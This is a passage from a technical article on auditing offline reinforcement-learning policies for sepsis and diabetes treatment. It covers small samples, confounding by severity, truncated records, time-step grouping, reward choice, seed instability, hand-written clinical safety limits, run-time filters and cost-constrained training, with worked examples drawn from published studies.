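The six cases are compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from 54% to 100%. The interval for the common treatment is much narrower, about 87% to 96%. But the search for the best policy compares only the estimates, not their intervals. The AI Clinician's minimum of five cases does not solve the problem, since the interval for five survivors out of five starts at 48%.

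Ji and colleagues then looked at the 100 states where clinicians had taken the recommended action least often. Each recommendation was based on an average of 6.4 cases, compared with 154.5 for the most common action. The most common action included no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states, but the policy recommended one in 87. In 49 of those 87, the recommended dose was in the upper half of the doses clinicians gave when they used the drug. The 100 states accounted for 26.2% of the steps in the training data, so they could affect the policy's overall tendency.

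Chance could produce much of this pattern. Of the 25 possible actions, 20 include a vasopressor and 10 include a large dose. A policy that chose among them at random would recommend a vasopressor in about 80 of 100 states and a large dose in about 40. The AI Clinician chooses from fewer actions because it removes the rarest ones, but the comparison shows how noise can bias a policy towards more treatment when the usual dose is zero.

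To check for this cause, an auditor can calculate the mean signed deviation separately for recommendations based on many cases and for those based on few. If the excess appears only among those based on few cases, small samples are the likely explanation, and the usual remedy is to keep the policy within the data support.

More cases may not help if the records contain little information about the doses' effects. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, used data from 33,779 patients to train models to predict how the severity of sepsis would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. Models given the fluid and vasopressor doses predicted hardly better than models without them. Replacing the real doses with zeros or shuffled doses also made little difference. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have failed to make good use of the doses. But if the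 doses do predict so little, large differences between their Q-values are suspect.

### Sicker patients receive more treatment

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. Unless the model can fully account for how sick they were, the treatment will look harmful. Imagine a state that contains 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill patients whom the model cannot tell apart. A high dose raises survival from 60% to 65% in the severe group and makes no difference in the mild group, where 95% survive. Doctors give the high dose to 80 of the severely ill patients and 20 of the mildly ill:

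| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 52 of 80 survive | 12 of 20 survive |
| Mildly ill | 19 of 20 survive | 76 of 80 survive |
| All patients | 71 of 100 survive | 88 of 100 survive |

The high dose helps some patients and harms none, yet the overall survival rate among patients who receive it is 17 percentage points lower. A policy trained on these records would recommend the low dose for everyone.

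One sign of this problem is a high estimated value for giving no treatment at all, as Drudi and colleagues found. Another is a policy that treats the sickest patients less aggressively than doctors do. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues trained sepsis policies on 7,956 patients from MIMIC-III. Doctors commonly gave high-risk patients the maximum doses of both fluid and vasopressor, but the policies rarely recommended them. In patients with SOFA scores below 5, the policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give a vasopressor. Lu and colleagues suspect that the policies did not properly account for severity. They also note that both tendencies involve treatments doctors rarely chose for such patients, so the estimates behind them are extrapolations.

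Missing information can also make treatment look better than it is. When Lu and colleagues left past treatment out of the patient's state, their main policy recommended a vasopressor at every step, compared with 60% of steps when past treatment was included. They explain that patients who have already had large amounts of fluid or vasopressor are less likely to receive more and more likely to do badly. If the state omits those earlier doses, patients who are still receiving treatment look healthier than the others, and the treatment appears to be the reason. A policy that treats nearly everyone at nearly every step may therefore have been trained without the treatment history.

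The auditor can also change one measurement, hold the others fixed, and see whether the recommended dose rises or falls. Ren and Liao report that a model called MedDT lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, although rising lactate is a warning sign in sepsis and guidelines support the opposite change. A model could learn this pattern from the records of dying patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, so the auditor should check whether it persists when those patients are excluded.

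A more formal check is covariate balance. The analyst estimates how likely each patient was to receive the treatment they got, then gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely. If the estimates are right, the weighted groups should be similar in age, blood pressure and other characteristics. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* applies this check to the standard sepsis problem and concludes that either the existing studies have a high risk of bias or the check does not work well enough over so many steps. With 25 actions per step, there are 390,625 possible treatment sequences after four steps, so few patients share any one of them and the weighted averages become unstable. The paper describes good balance as necessary but not sufficient for a valid comparison, so achieving it would not rule out bias.

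### Records that stop at a fixed time

Many patients stay in intensive care for longer than the records cover. The AI Clinician's public code allows at most 20 four-hour steps. If a patient is still in intensive care when the record ends, the code adds a transition to survival or death, depending on whether the patient was alive at 90 days.

The model does not track how many steps have passed, so it cannot learn that these jumps happen only at the end. Suppose 100 patients remain in the same state for exactly 20 steps. The records contain 2,000 steps and 100 endings, so the model estimates a 5% chance that a stay will end at each step. In a simulation, about 40% of stays would end within the first 10 steps, although none of the real ones did. The average length would still be 20 steps if the simulation had no maximum. Ji and colleagues note that in their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues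 checked only average lengths, which can hide this problem.

These artificial endings can also make heavy treatment seem to lead directly to survival. A patient who is still on a high vasopressor dose when the records stop, and who recovers weeks later, appears to go straight from the high dose to survival. In the training data, the records were cut short in this way for 1,714 stays in which the patient survived to 90 days. In 10.3% of those stays, the patient was on a vasopressor at the last recorded step.

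An auditor can separate this fault from the policy's own choices by simulating patients under the treatment choices clinicians made in the records. If the model of illness is accurate, the simulated stays should be about as long as the real ones, because the model and the treatment choices come from the same records. Ji and colleagues found that the simulated stays were still too short, so the fault lay in the model of illness.

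### Four-hour steps

Long time steps can hide treatment changes that happen within them. The AI Clinician records the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour step, so a patient who comes off norepinephrine at 8:30 and leaves intensive care at noon counts as on the drug in her last step. Among the 8,271 training stays that ended with discharge and survival, 4.9% had a vasopressor in the final step and 2.6% had a large dose. Among simulated patients who left intensive care and survived under the policy, the figures were 52.8% and 31.2%. Ji and colleagues suggest that the four-hour steps, together with the cut-off, led the model to treat leaving on a vasopressor as a good outcome.

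Grouping data into time steps can also reverse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is high at 10:20 and a nurse increases her insulin at 10:34. In hourly data, a common method pairs the insulin change with her average blood sugar from 9:00 to 10:00. The high reading then appears to follow the extra insulin, as though the insulin had caused it. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) looked for such reversals in 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. Grouping reversed the order in over 70% of the pairs in which an insulin change followed an abnormal reading, and longer steps made the problem worse.

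Frost and colleagues then trained policies on data from simulated patients with diabetes. All the policies trained on four-hour steps performed worse than the simulated clinician who had generated the data. This does not show how large the effect would be in sepsis, because the simulated decisions came at random times and the simulated patients were simpler than real ones. But regrouping data into regular steps is common, and 43 of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed used data prepared this way.

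Lu and colleagues compared one-hour and four-hour steps in sepsis and concluded that longer steps make policies more aggressive. Their action counts are less clear about vasopressors:

| Share of steps with treatment | Clinicians, 1 hour | Policy, 1 hour | Clinicians, 4 hours | Policy, 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any vasopressor | 16% | 60% | 26% | 71% |
| Any fluid | 40% | 32% | 49% | 68% |

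The policy used vasopressors more often with four-hour steps than with one-hour steps, but so did clinicians, because a longer step is more likely to include some treatment. The gap between them hardly changed, at 44 percentage points with one-hour steps and 45 with four-hour steps. However, the policy gave fluid less often than clinicians did with one-hour steps and more often with four-hour steps. An auditor should therefore regroup the clinicians' doses into steps of the same length as the policy's before comparing them.

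In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) later compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays. Steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable estimated results with one way of modelling clinicians' choices, but the pattern changed with another. Shorter steps are therefore worth testing, but may not produce a better policy.

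### A reward that leaves something out

A policy can also favour the wrong amount of treatment because its reward does not match what doctors and patients want. Tan and colleagues note that clinically meaningful outcomes are sparse, delayed and hard to specify. For example, the care of the man with lung cancer eventually turned to comfort, but the policy was rewarded only for survival.

In *Deep Normed Embeddings for Patient Representation*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) showed how much the reward can change a policy's tendency to favour more or less treatment. They trained a neural network to give each septic patient a risk score between 0 and 1, and used it to build three rewards. The first was given only at the end of the stay, based on whether the patient survived. The second also rewarded each hourly fall in risk and penalised each rise. The third gave these changes ten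 times as much weight and added a penalty for remaining at high risk.

With the end-of-stay reward alone, the policy recommended no treatment in 52.7% of states, compared with 27.8% for clinicians. That figure is an average over the recommendations of several networks. When Nanayakkara and colleagues averaged the networks' Q-values first and then chose an action, it rose to 65%. The table uses this second method:

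| Share of states | Clinicians | End of stay only | With changes in risk | With larger changes and high-risk penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 27.8% | 65.0% | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| Any vasopressor | 16.5% | 6.2% | 43.3% | 9.3% |
| Higher fluid level, no vasopressor | 31.8% | 9% | 18.3% | 58.2% |

The policy rewarded for changes in risk used vasopressors far more often than clinicians did, and the other two used them less often. The policy with the high-risk penalty left about as many states untreated as clinicians did, but it relied much more on fluid. Nanayakkara and colleagues suspect that it avoided vasopressors because clinicians mostly give them to high-risk patients, so the records link the drug with the states that the reward penalises. If so, the reward would have made the confounding worse.

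However, end-of-stay rewards do not always lead to less treatment. The AI Clinician has such a reward and favors vasopressors. Lu and colleagues found that policies trained with long-term rewards recommended high fluid doses more often than those trained with their hourly reward. *medR* (2026) cites earlier evidence that even small changes in a reward's weights can profoundly change a policy. An auditor cannot predict from the type of reward whether a policy will favor more or less treatment, and has to retrain it with other reasonable rewards to see whether the tendency persists.

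### Training the same policy again

The tendency can change even when the data and the reward stay the same. A setting called the seed determines the random numbers from which a neural network starts training. Lu and colleagues trained their policy repeatedly, changing only the seed. The share of steps with a vasopressor ranged from 52% to 73%, and the share with the highest dose from 8% to 23%. The policies had similar estimated values, which gave no good reason to prefer one over another. Replacing one standard type of network with another raised the share of steps with a vasopressor from 60% to 77%, and there was no medical reason to prefer either type.

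All of these policies used vasopressors much more often than clinicians, who gave them in 16% of steps, but the size of the gap varied between policies. An auditor who had seen only one policy could have reported a precise figure that depended largely on the seed.

If policies trained the same way on the same data consistently favour more treatment, or consistently favour less, chance in training is a less likely explanation. Confounding, an early cut-off or a poor reward could still be the cause, because each would affect all of those policies. Many sepsis policies have favoured vasopressors, for example, but giving vasopressors earlier did not improve survival in the ARISE FLUIDS trial.

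A policy's tendency is more likely to reflect a clinical insight if it is based on many cases, persists when the auditor changes the random seed, time step and reward, and still makes sense to clinicians who read the patients' notes. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for specific situations in which policies trained in different ways agree. Medical experts could then judge whether each recommendation is plausible, and epidemiologists could estimate its effect with more stable methods. The recommendation would still be a hypothesis, but it would be narrow enough to test in a trial.

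The table lists causes to check first. Several can be present at once, so finding one does not rule out the others.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Extra treatment appears mainly where few patients received it | Small samples | Count the cases and calculate confidence intervals |
| The policy undertreats the sickest patients, or giving no drugs scores well | Missing information about severity | Add measures of severity and other illnesses, then test covariate balance |
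| The dose falls as a warning sign gets worse | Confounding, or records of withdrawn treatment | Change one measurement at a time, and repeat without patients receiving comfort care |
| The policy treats nearly everyone at nearly every step | Missing treatment history | Add earlier doses to the state and retrain |
| Simulated stays end too soon | Records that stop at a fixed time | Simulate recorded practice and compare the full range of lengths |
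| Simulated patients go home on vasopressors | Long time steps, or records that stop at a fixed time | Read the original timings and retrain with shorter steps |
| A problem seems to follow the treatment given for it | Time steps that reverse cause and effect | Compare the order of events before and after grouping |
| The policy keeps treating patients whose care has turned to comfort | Incomplete reward | Read the notes for treatment goals and try other rewards |
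| The tendency changes when only the seed changes | Unstable training | Train several times and report the range |

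## Writing clinical limits and enforcing them on each recommendation

Some causes of a bad tendency, such as missing information about severity, may never be fully fixable. Developers can still write limits against recommendations that should not reach a patient whatever the cause, such as the highest dose of a vasopressor for someone whose blood pressure is already high. A computer can easily check every recommendation against these limits, but it is much harder to write a limit that catches dangerous recommendations without also catching good ones.

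### From a worry to a rule

"The policy might give too much vasopressor" is too vague for a computer to check. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, turned this worry into a rule for the AI Clinician. Written out in full, it has five parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition on the patient | Blood pressure is already high |
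| Condition on the action | The policy recommends the maximum vasopressor dose |
| Thresholds | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mm Hg, dose above 0.65 µg/kg/min |
| Reason | Excessive pressure can cause organ failure, bleeding and stroke |
| Known exception | Some brain injuries, where doctors may aim for a high pressure |

The computer needs only the first three parts. Reviewers can use the reason to judge whether the thresholds are set correctly, and clinicians can use the exception to recognize when they may need to override the rule.

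Safety engineers have methods for finding such worries systematically. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used one that grew out of safety reviews of chemical plants. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant identified hazards by applying a fixed set of guidewords to the step "give vasopressor". "Omission" led to giving no vasopressor, "commission" to giving one unnecessarily, and "late" to a delay. "Incorrect" led to three hazards, which were the wrong drug, the wrong dose, and a sudden change of dose. They left out "early" because researchers were still studying whether vasopressors should start sooner. A team that worries only about overtreatment could easily miss the hazards of omission and delay.

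The wording of the action matters as much as the threshold. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, built policies for type 2 diabetes that choose among 13 actions at each clinic visit. Four rules, taken from clinical guidelines, apply to them:

- Do not add a biguanide, the drug group that includes metformin, if the patient's estimated kidney filtration rate is below 30 mL/min/1.73 m².
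- Do not add an SGLT2 inhibitor if that rate is below 45.
- Do not add a GLP-1 drug if the patient has had pancreatitis.
- Do not add a sulphonylurea if the patient is over 70.

Each of these rules only blocks starting a new drug. The 13 actions also include keeping or raising the doses of drugs the patient already takes. If a patient on metformin has a filtration rate that falls to 25, the policy could therefore recommend raising the dose without breaking any rule. It would be safer to check the treatment the patient would end up with.

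### Ceilings, floors and limits on change

A ceiling caps the amount of treatment, a floor sets a minimum for patients who need it, and a limit on change restricts how much the treatment can change in one step.

Norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a change of dose affects the patient almost at once. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. Jia and colleagues therefore counted how many of 2,160 test patients had a dose change of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min between consecutive steps. Clinicians made such a change in 60 patients (3%), while a deep reinforcement-learning policy for sepsis recommended one in 756 (35%). Adding the latest dose change to the patient's state and penalising large jumps during training reduced the policy's count to 170 (8%), still nearly three times the clinicians'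 figure. The researchers considered their requirement met, but it was only that sudden changes "shall be close to clinician practice", with no numerical limit.

Which jumps the threshold blocks also depends on the dose levels. The policy chose among five, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min. A jump from no drug to the top level breaks the limit, but a jump from 0.04 to 0.786 passes because the change is 0.746, which is only slightly smaller. Before setting a limit on change, a developer should list every jump the policy can make and check which ones would exceed it. The change should also be measured from the patient's current dose, since the doctor may have ignored the previous recommendation.

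A weakness of both ceilings and limits on change is that a policy can satisfy them by giving no drug. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) report an example in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*. A sepsis policy they trained without safety constraints recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 µg/kg/min 7.44% of the time, compared with 2.27% for clinicians. Another policy, which they trained with a cost function written by hand, never exceeded that threshold, but its highest recommended dose was 0.00.

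Only a floor would have caught that policy. Ren and Liao found that MedDT lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose. A floor could also catch this fault, but a ceiling could not, because it only blocks doses that are too high.

### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

Festor, Komorowski and colleagues set two lower and two upper limits on the AI Clinician's recommendations and checked them at 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III. Two of the limits use central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the patient's circulation is.

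| Hazardous choice | Patients it applies to | Decision points where it applies | Clinicians made this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B. Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. No fluid | Mean arterial pressure 55 or below, central venous pressure 5 or below | 661 | 356 (54%) |
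| D. More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | Mean arterial pressure 75 or above, central venous pressure 15 or above, and more than 10 litres of fluid retained | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than clinicians in all four situations, though the difference for hazard C was not statistically significant. The test did not account for repeated decisions about the same patient, so the other three differences are less certain than their p-values suggest.

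Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a clinician's recorded decision met one of the four definitions. They chose 30 by trial and error, looking for a penalty large enough to change the policy.

| | Hazardous choices | Share of decision points | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% | 99.5 |
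| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% | 90 |

(The clinicians' choices in the first table add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than this total. Some decisions can meet two definitions, such as A and C.)

The paper's headline result is that the retrained policy made 12% fewer hazardous choices than clinicians, but the original policy had already achieved half of that reduction. Retraining with the penalty removed 1,150 of the original policy's 20,079 hazardous choices, or about 6%.

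A penalty lowers an action's value without ruling the action out. If a hazardous action has a Q-value of 80 and the best alternative has 40, a penalty of 30 still leaves the hazardous action ahead by 10. A larger penalty would prevent more of these choices, but it could also distort the policy elsewhere.

After retraining with the penalty, the policy also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. Festor and colleagues suggest this may be to correct low blood pressure that had gone untreated. Most of the hazardous choices in the clinicians' records were Hazard A, so most of the penalties were for giving too little. Safety rules can make a policy more aggressive if their minimum doses apply more often than their maximum doses.

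The estimated values are a poor measure of how much performance the policy lost in retraining. Festor and colleagues point out that some fall was expected, because the new reward includes the penalties and the old one did not. To compare the two policies fairly, an evaluator would score both on survival alone. The figure of 99.5 is also hard to believe. If survival is still worth 100 points and death −100, as in the original AI Clinician, that figure would mean almost every patient with sepsis survives.

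### Disputed thresholds

Festor and colleagues describe the four hazards as examples of "'obviously' dangerous" decisions. Yet clinicians made choice A at more than half of the decision points where it was possible. Either they routinely leave dangerously low pressure untreated, or the rule also counts other decisions as hazards.

Festor and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. Among the clinicians' decisions, choice A was associated with lower SOFA scores, lower lactate and no sedation. They suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some of the others were dying patients who were no longer receiving active treatment and whom the researchers had failed to exclude. Hazard B can also be legitimate. For example, arteries can go into spasm after bleeding around the brain, and doctors may use vasopressors to raise blood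 pressure to abnormally high levels.

The same rule also misses patients. The imaginary woman with pneumonia had a mean arterial pressure of 58, below the initial target of 65 but above the threshold of 55, so a policy that left her untreated would pass the check. Raising the threshold to 65 would protect her, but it would also flag many more stable patients whose doctors had decided to wait.

Because there is no agreed cut-off for low or high pressure, Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison between clinicians and the AI Clinician over a range of thresholds, and their conclusions held. A range works well for an audit, but a system that has to block or allow a recommendation at the bedside needs one number. One compromise is to warn at a milder threshold and block at an extreme one, where doctors are most likely to agree. This fits a safety engineering idea that Festor and colleagues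 also draw on, of dividing a system's states into safe, warning and catastrophic.

Hazards C and D also rely on central venous pressure, which is a poor measure of whether a patient needs fluid. Festor and colleagues used it because the records held nothing better. They also list hazards they did not cover, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid on the lungs. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*, their approach can work for any reinforcement-learning system if researchers can define undesirable behaviour. Such behaviour is hard to define for sepsis treatment.

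### Limits inferred from clinicians' records

Fang and colleagues make a more basic objection to fixed thresholds, which is that patients differ in how much of a drug they can tolerate. A dose of 0.6 µg/kg/min might be dangerous for one patient and necessary for another. They propose to infer the limits from what clinicians did, an approach called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. It has four steps:

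1. Train a model on the records to predict what clinicians will do next and how the patient will respond.
2. Use the model to generate courses of treatment that aim for an unusually high reward. The assumption is that such courses are likely to break limits that clinicians respected.
3. Train a second model to give a low cost to the real courses of treatment and a high cost to the generated ones. This model takes account of the patient's history as well as their current condition.
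4. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost below a ceiling.

The inferred costs rose with SOFA scores and lactate, and when blood pressure or heart rate left the normal range. The resulting policy recommended vasopressors, unlike the policy with the hand-written cost, but never at a dose above 0.75 µg/kg/min.

However, its highest dose was only 0.11. Fang and colleagues call this more appropriate than no drug at all, but they also give 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range, so even patients in severe shock would get no more than a dose near the bottom of that range. They also report a typical error of 1.13 between the policy's vasopressor doses and the clinicians', compared with 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug. The larger error is hard to reconcile with the 0.11 maximum, because a policy that stays between 0 and 0.11 could not be so far from the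 clinicians on the same scale.

Their main measure of quality also favours undertreatment. They took equal numbers of survivors and patients who died, picked the half whose doses were closest to the policy's, and calculated what share of that half had survived. For vasopressors, the policy with inferred limits scored 65%, the policy that never gave any scored 60%, and the policy trained without constraints scored 51%. Patients who receive little vasopressor are usually less ill, so a policy that recommends little will resemble the treatment of survivors whether or not it would help anyone.

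Even with better data, a method that infers limits from clinicians' decisions will learn that leaving low blood pressure untreated is acceptable if clinicians do so at half of the relevant decision points. Because dying patients received high doses, it may also learn that high doses are dangerous. A written limit such as "above 95 mm Hg" is easier for a hospital committee to debate than the output of a neural network.

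A readable rule can still vary between patients. If the doctor enters a target pressure for each patient, the rule can forbid the highest doses once the pressure is well above that target, instead of above 95 for everyone. A patient with a brain injury would then have a higher limit because the doctor had set a higher target. Inferred limits could help show where a fixed threshold fits badly, and clinicians could then decide whether to change it.

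### Removing forbidden actions or clipping the dose

Developers can enforce a rule as a hard limit, which removes or changes a forbidden recommendation before anyone can act on it. The two usual ways of doing this can lead to different doses.

One is to remove every forbidden action and choose the best of the rest. Nambiar and colleagues write this as

π(s) = argmax Q(s, a), over the actions a in A(s)

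where A(s) is the set of actions that the rules allow for a patient in state s. The other way is clipping, which takes the dose the policy originally chose and moves it to the nearest allowed one.

Suppose that a policy chooses among five vasopressor levels, and that a ceiling forbids anything above level 2 for this patient:

| Dose level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
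| Allowed? | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Without the ceiling, the policy would choose level 4. Removing the levels above the ceiling leaves levels 0, 1 and 2, and the policy then chooses level 1 because it has the highest remaining Q-value, 3.6. Clipping instead moves level 4 down to the nearest allowed level, level 2, which has a Q-value of 3.1. If the Q-values are right, clipping loses 0.5 in Q-value compared with removal, with no benefit in return.

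Clipping relies on the assumption that doses closer to the policy's first choice are better. That is false in this example, because the Q-values rise, dip and rise again. The dip may be real, but it may also be noise because few similar patients received that dose, in which case removal would base its choice on noise. If level 0 had a Q-value of 3.7 instead of 3.0, removal would select no drug for a patient for whom the policy had preferred the maximum dose. Because a ceiling meant to prevent an overdose can lead to a needed drug being withheld, ceilings and floors should be enforced together.

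The Q-values are also a problem because they depend on the actions the policy would choose later. Level 1 might score well now only because the policy would follow it with level 4, which the filter would also block. The cleaner solution is to apply the rules during training as well, so that the Q-values never depend on a forbidden later action. The AI Clinician's minimum of five cases per action was already applied during training.

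Sometimes no dose satisfies every rule. For example, if a patient is on 0.60 µg/kg/min and their blood pressure has risen to 100, one rule might cap the dose at 0.30 while another forbids changes of more than 0.10 per step. The developers must decide in advance which rule takes priority, or have the software make no recommendation and alert the doctor.

### What filters have done in tests

A run-time filter applies hard limits to each recommendation as the policy makes it. Nambiar and colleagues tested one on records from a Singapore registry of 71,863 people with diabetes. They compared policies trained with conservative Q-learning, a method that discourages actions clinicians rarely took, with a policy trained by a more common method without that restraint. Before filtering, their standard conservative policy followed each of the filter's four rules in at least 98.7% of the visits where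 the rule applied, compared with 88% to 94% for the other policy.

The filter therefore changed few of the conservative policy's recommendations, and that policy's estimated value rose only from 3.65 to 3.70. The other policy's value rose from −3.06 to −0.19, though the results varied widely between training runs. Nambiar and colleagues also trained a conservative policy on data in which they made rare treatments more common. This policy recommended more intensive treatment in 76% of visits by patients with high blood sugar, and the filter reduced that to 69%. The policy's value fell from 5.72 to 4.67, again with wide variation. All of these values are estimates from past records.

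They also proved a limit on how much value a filter can cost. Compared with the best policy that obeys the rules, the filtered policy falls short by at most the original policy's own shortfall plus

(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ) × the summed probability of forbidden choices

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards at a single step. This is a very loose bound. The diabetes reward runs from −6 to 1 per visit, so if γ were 0.99, the multiplier would be 700. But it does show what the potential loss depends on, which is how often the policy underneath makes forbidden choices.

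A filter intervened far more often in the two-stage framework from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026). Zhang and Mi first trained a policy with penalties for breaking four constraints based on the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. They tested it on ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment built from MIMIC-III. The policy had the lowest violation rate of those they compared, but it still broke a constraint in 22.88% of cases. Adding a run-time filter, which changed about 21% of the policy's decisions, reduced the rate to 0.41%. Zhang and Mi describe this as a 97.2% reduction, but their figures give 98.2%.

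The remaining 0.41% may come from simulated states in which no available action satisfies all four constraints, since a filter that blocks every forbidden action should otherwise leave none. In a simulated environment, researchers can check this exactly instead of counting violations in sample runs. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes software that maps every state a trained sepsis policy can reach in ICU-Sepsis and calculates the probabilities of specified events. The results are exact for the simulation, which is only an estimate of how patients respond.

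Even a perfect filter checks only one recommendation at a time. A patient given 230 mL of fluid per hour would receive more than 16 litres in 72 hours, yet none of those recommendations would meet the definition of hazard D, which covers only rates above 240 mL per hour. A rule on total fluid would close this gap. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the policy during training, limiting both the doses and the states patients are expected to pass through. Its guarantee covers whole courses of treatment, but it holds only with high probability and relies on a model of how patients respond. The two methods complement each other, because a filter can enforce limits on each dose with certainty but cannot guarantee where a series of doses will lead.

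### When the filter is busy

A filter that changes 21% of decisions determines much of the treatment. If each of 18 decisions in a stay had an independent 21% chance of being changed, only about 1% of patients would have no decisions changed (0.79¹⁸ ≈ 0.014). In practice, the changes would probably cluster in certain patients, but treatment would still depend on both the policy and the filter. An estimate of the policy's performance alone does not apply to the two combined, which need to be evaluated together.

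Frequent triggering also shows that the policy has not learned the limits, and there is no reason to think its recommendations are better just inside them. Suppose a policy recommends the highest vasopressor dose for nearly everyone, and the filter blocks that dose when blood pressure is above 95. At a pressure of 90, the policy will still recommend the highest dose, and the filter will let it through. An auditor should therefore calculate signed deviations both before and after filtering. If the filter fails, for example because a blood pressure reading is missing, the patient is exposed to the policy's unfiltered recommendations.

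The rule can also be at fault. To tell whether the problem is the rule or the policy, the auditor can run the same filter on the doses clinicians gave. If it would have blocked the policy often and clinicians rarely, the problem is more likely the policy. Jia and colleagues found this pattern for jumps in vasopressor dose, which they counted in 35% of patients under the original policy and 3% under clinicians. If the filter would have blocked clinicians often too, someone should read a sample of those patients' notes before enforcing the rule, because the threshold may be wrong or the clinicians may have had reasons that the data do not record. The rule for hazard A needs this check, since it would have blocked clinicians at 54% of the decision points where it applied.

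## Reducing aggressiveness with penalties and cost limits during training

A filter doesn't change which actions the policy favors, so developers have to change the training to do that. They can penalize every aggressive action or limit how much aggressive treatment patients receive on average. Either way, they must decide how much benefit to give up for restraint, and too much restraint leaves the sickest patients undertreated.

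### A penalty for each aggressive step

The simplest penalty changes the reward at each step from r to

r′ = r − w · 1[a is aggressive]

where w is the weight of the penalty, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In offline reinforcement learning, the computer subtracts w from the reward at every recorded step where clinicians treated aggressively by this definition. Training then runs as usual.

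Q-values include future rewards, so they also include future penalties:

Q(s, a) = B(s, a) − w · N(s, a)

Here B is the expected benefit and N is the expected number of aggressive steps from now on, both discounted. Suppose a high dose now would end a patient's shock, while a moderate dose would leave her needing high doses at the next two steps. With γ at 0.99, N is 1 for the high dose and 0.99 + 0.98 = 1.97 for the moderate one, so the penalty favours the high dose. A penalty on aggressive steps can therefore lead a policy to treat more aggressively at first.

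The effect of w depends on its size relative to the rest of the reward. If the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, one extra percentage point of survival is worth 2 points. Festor and colleagues' 30-point penalty for a hazardous choice is then equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival. A penalty of 0.75 would be equivalent to less than 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be smaller than the noise in the Q-values.

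In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a large survival reward can leave smaller rewards with little effect. They trained ventilation policies on records from 12,572 patients, with a reward of up to 1 point per hour for keeping seven measurements, such as blood pH and oxygen saturation, within safe ranges. When they combined this with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the correlation between the Q-values and the safe-range reward was 0.04. It was −0.04 with the survival reward alone, so adding the safe-range reward made almost no difference.

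The correlation rose to 0.37 when they replaced the survival reward with one based on days alive and off the ventilator, and spread it over every step. They also subtracted 1 point per hour. Without that penalty, a policy could have collected more safe-range points by keeping patients on the ventilator longer.

### A limit on average cost

A cost limit starts from the amount of aggressive treatment that developers are willing to accept. Each step has a cost, c, which might be 1 for an aggressive action and 0 for any other. In the standard definition, which *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, a policy is acceptable if its expected total cost does not exceed a threshold. The task is to

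maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

where d is the limit. The usual way to solve this is to combine the two parts into one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[Σ rₜ] − λ (E[Σ cₜ] − d)

The multiplier, λ, is a penalty that the computer adjusts during training. The computer first improves the policy, π, for the current value of λ. It then compares the policy's average cost, C, with the limit and updates the multiplier:

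λ ← max(0, λ + η (C − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare.

Suppose that a limit allows an average of two high-dose steps per stay, and that η is 0.1. Three updates might look like this:

| Update | λ during training | Average high-dose steps | Adjustment | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.1 × (5.0 − 2) = +0.30 | 0.30 |
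| 2 | 0.30 | 3.5 | 0.1 × (3.5 − 2) = +0.15 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.1 × (1.5 − 2) = −0.05 | 0.40 |

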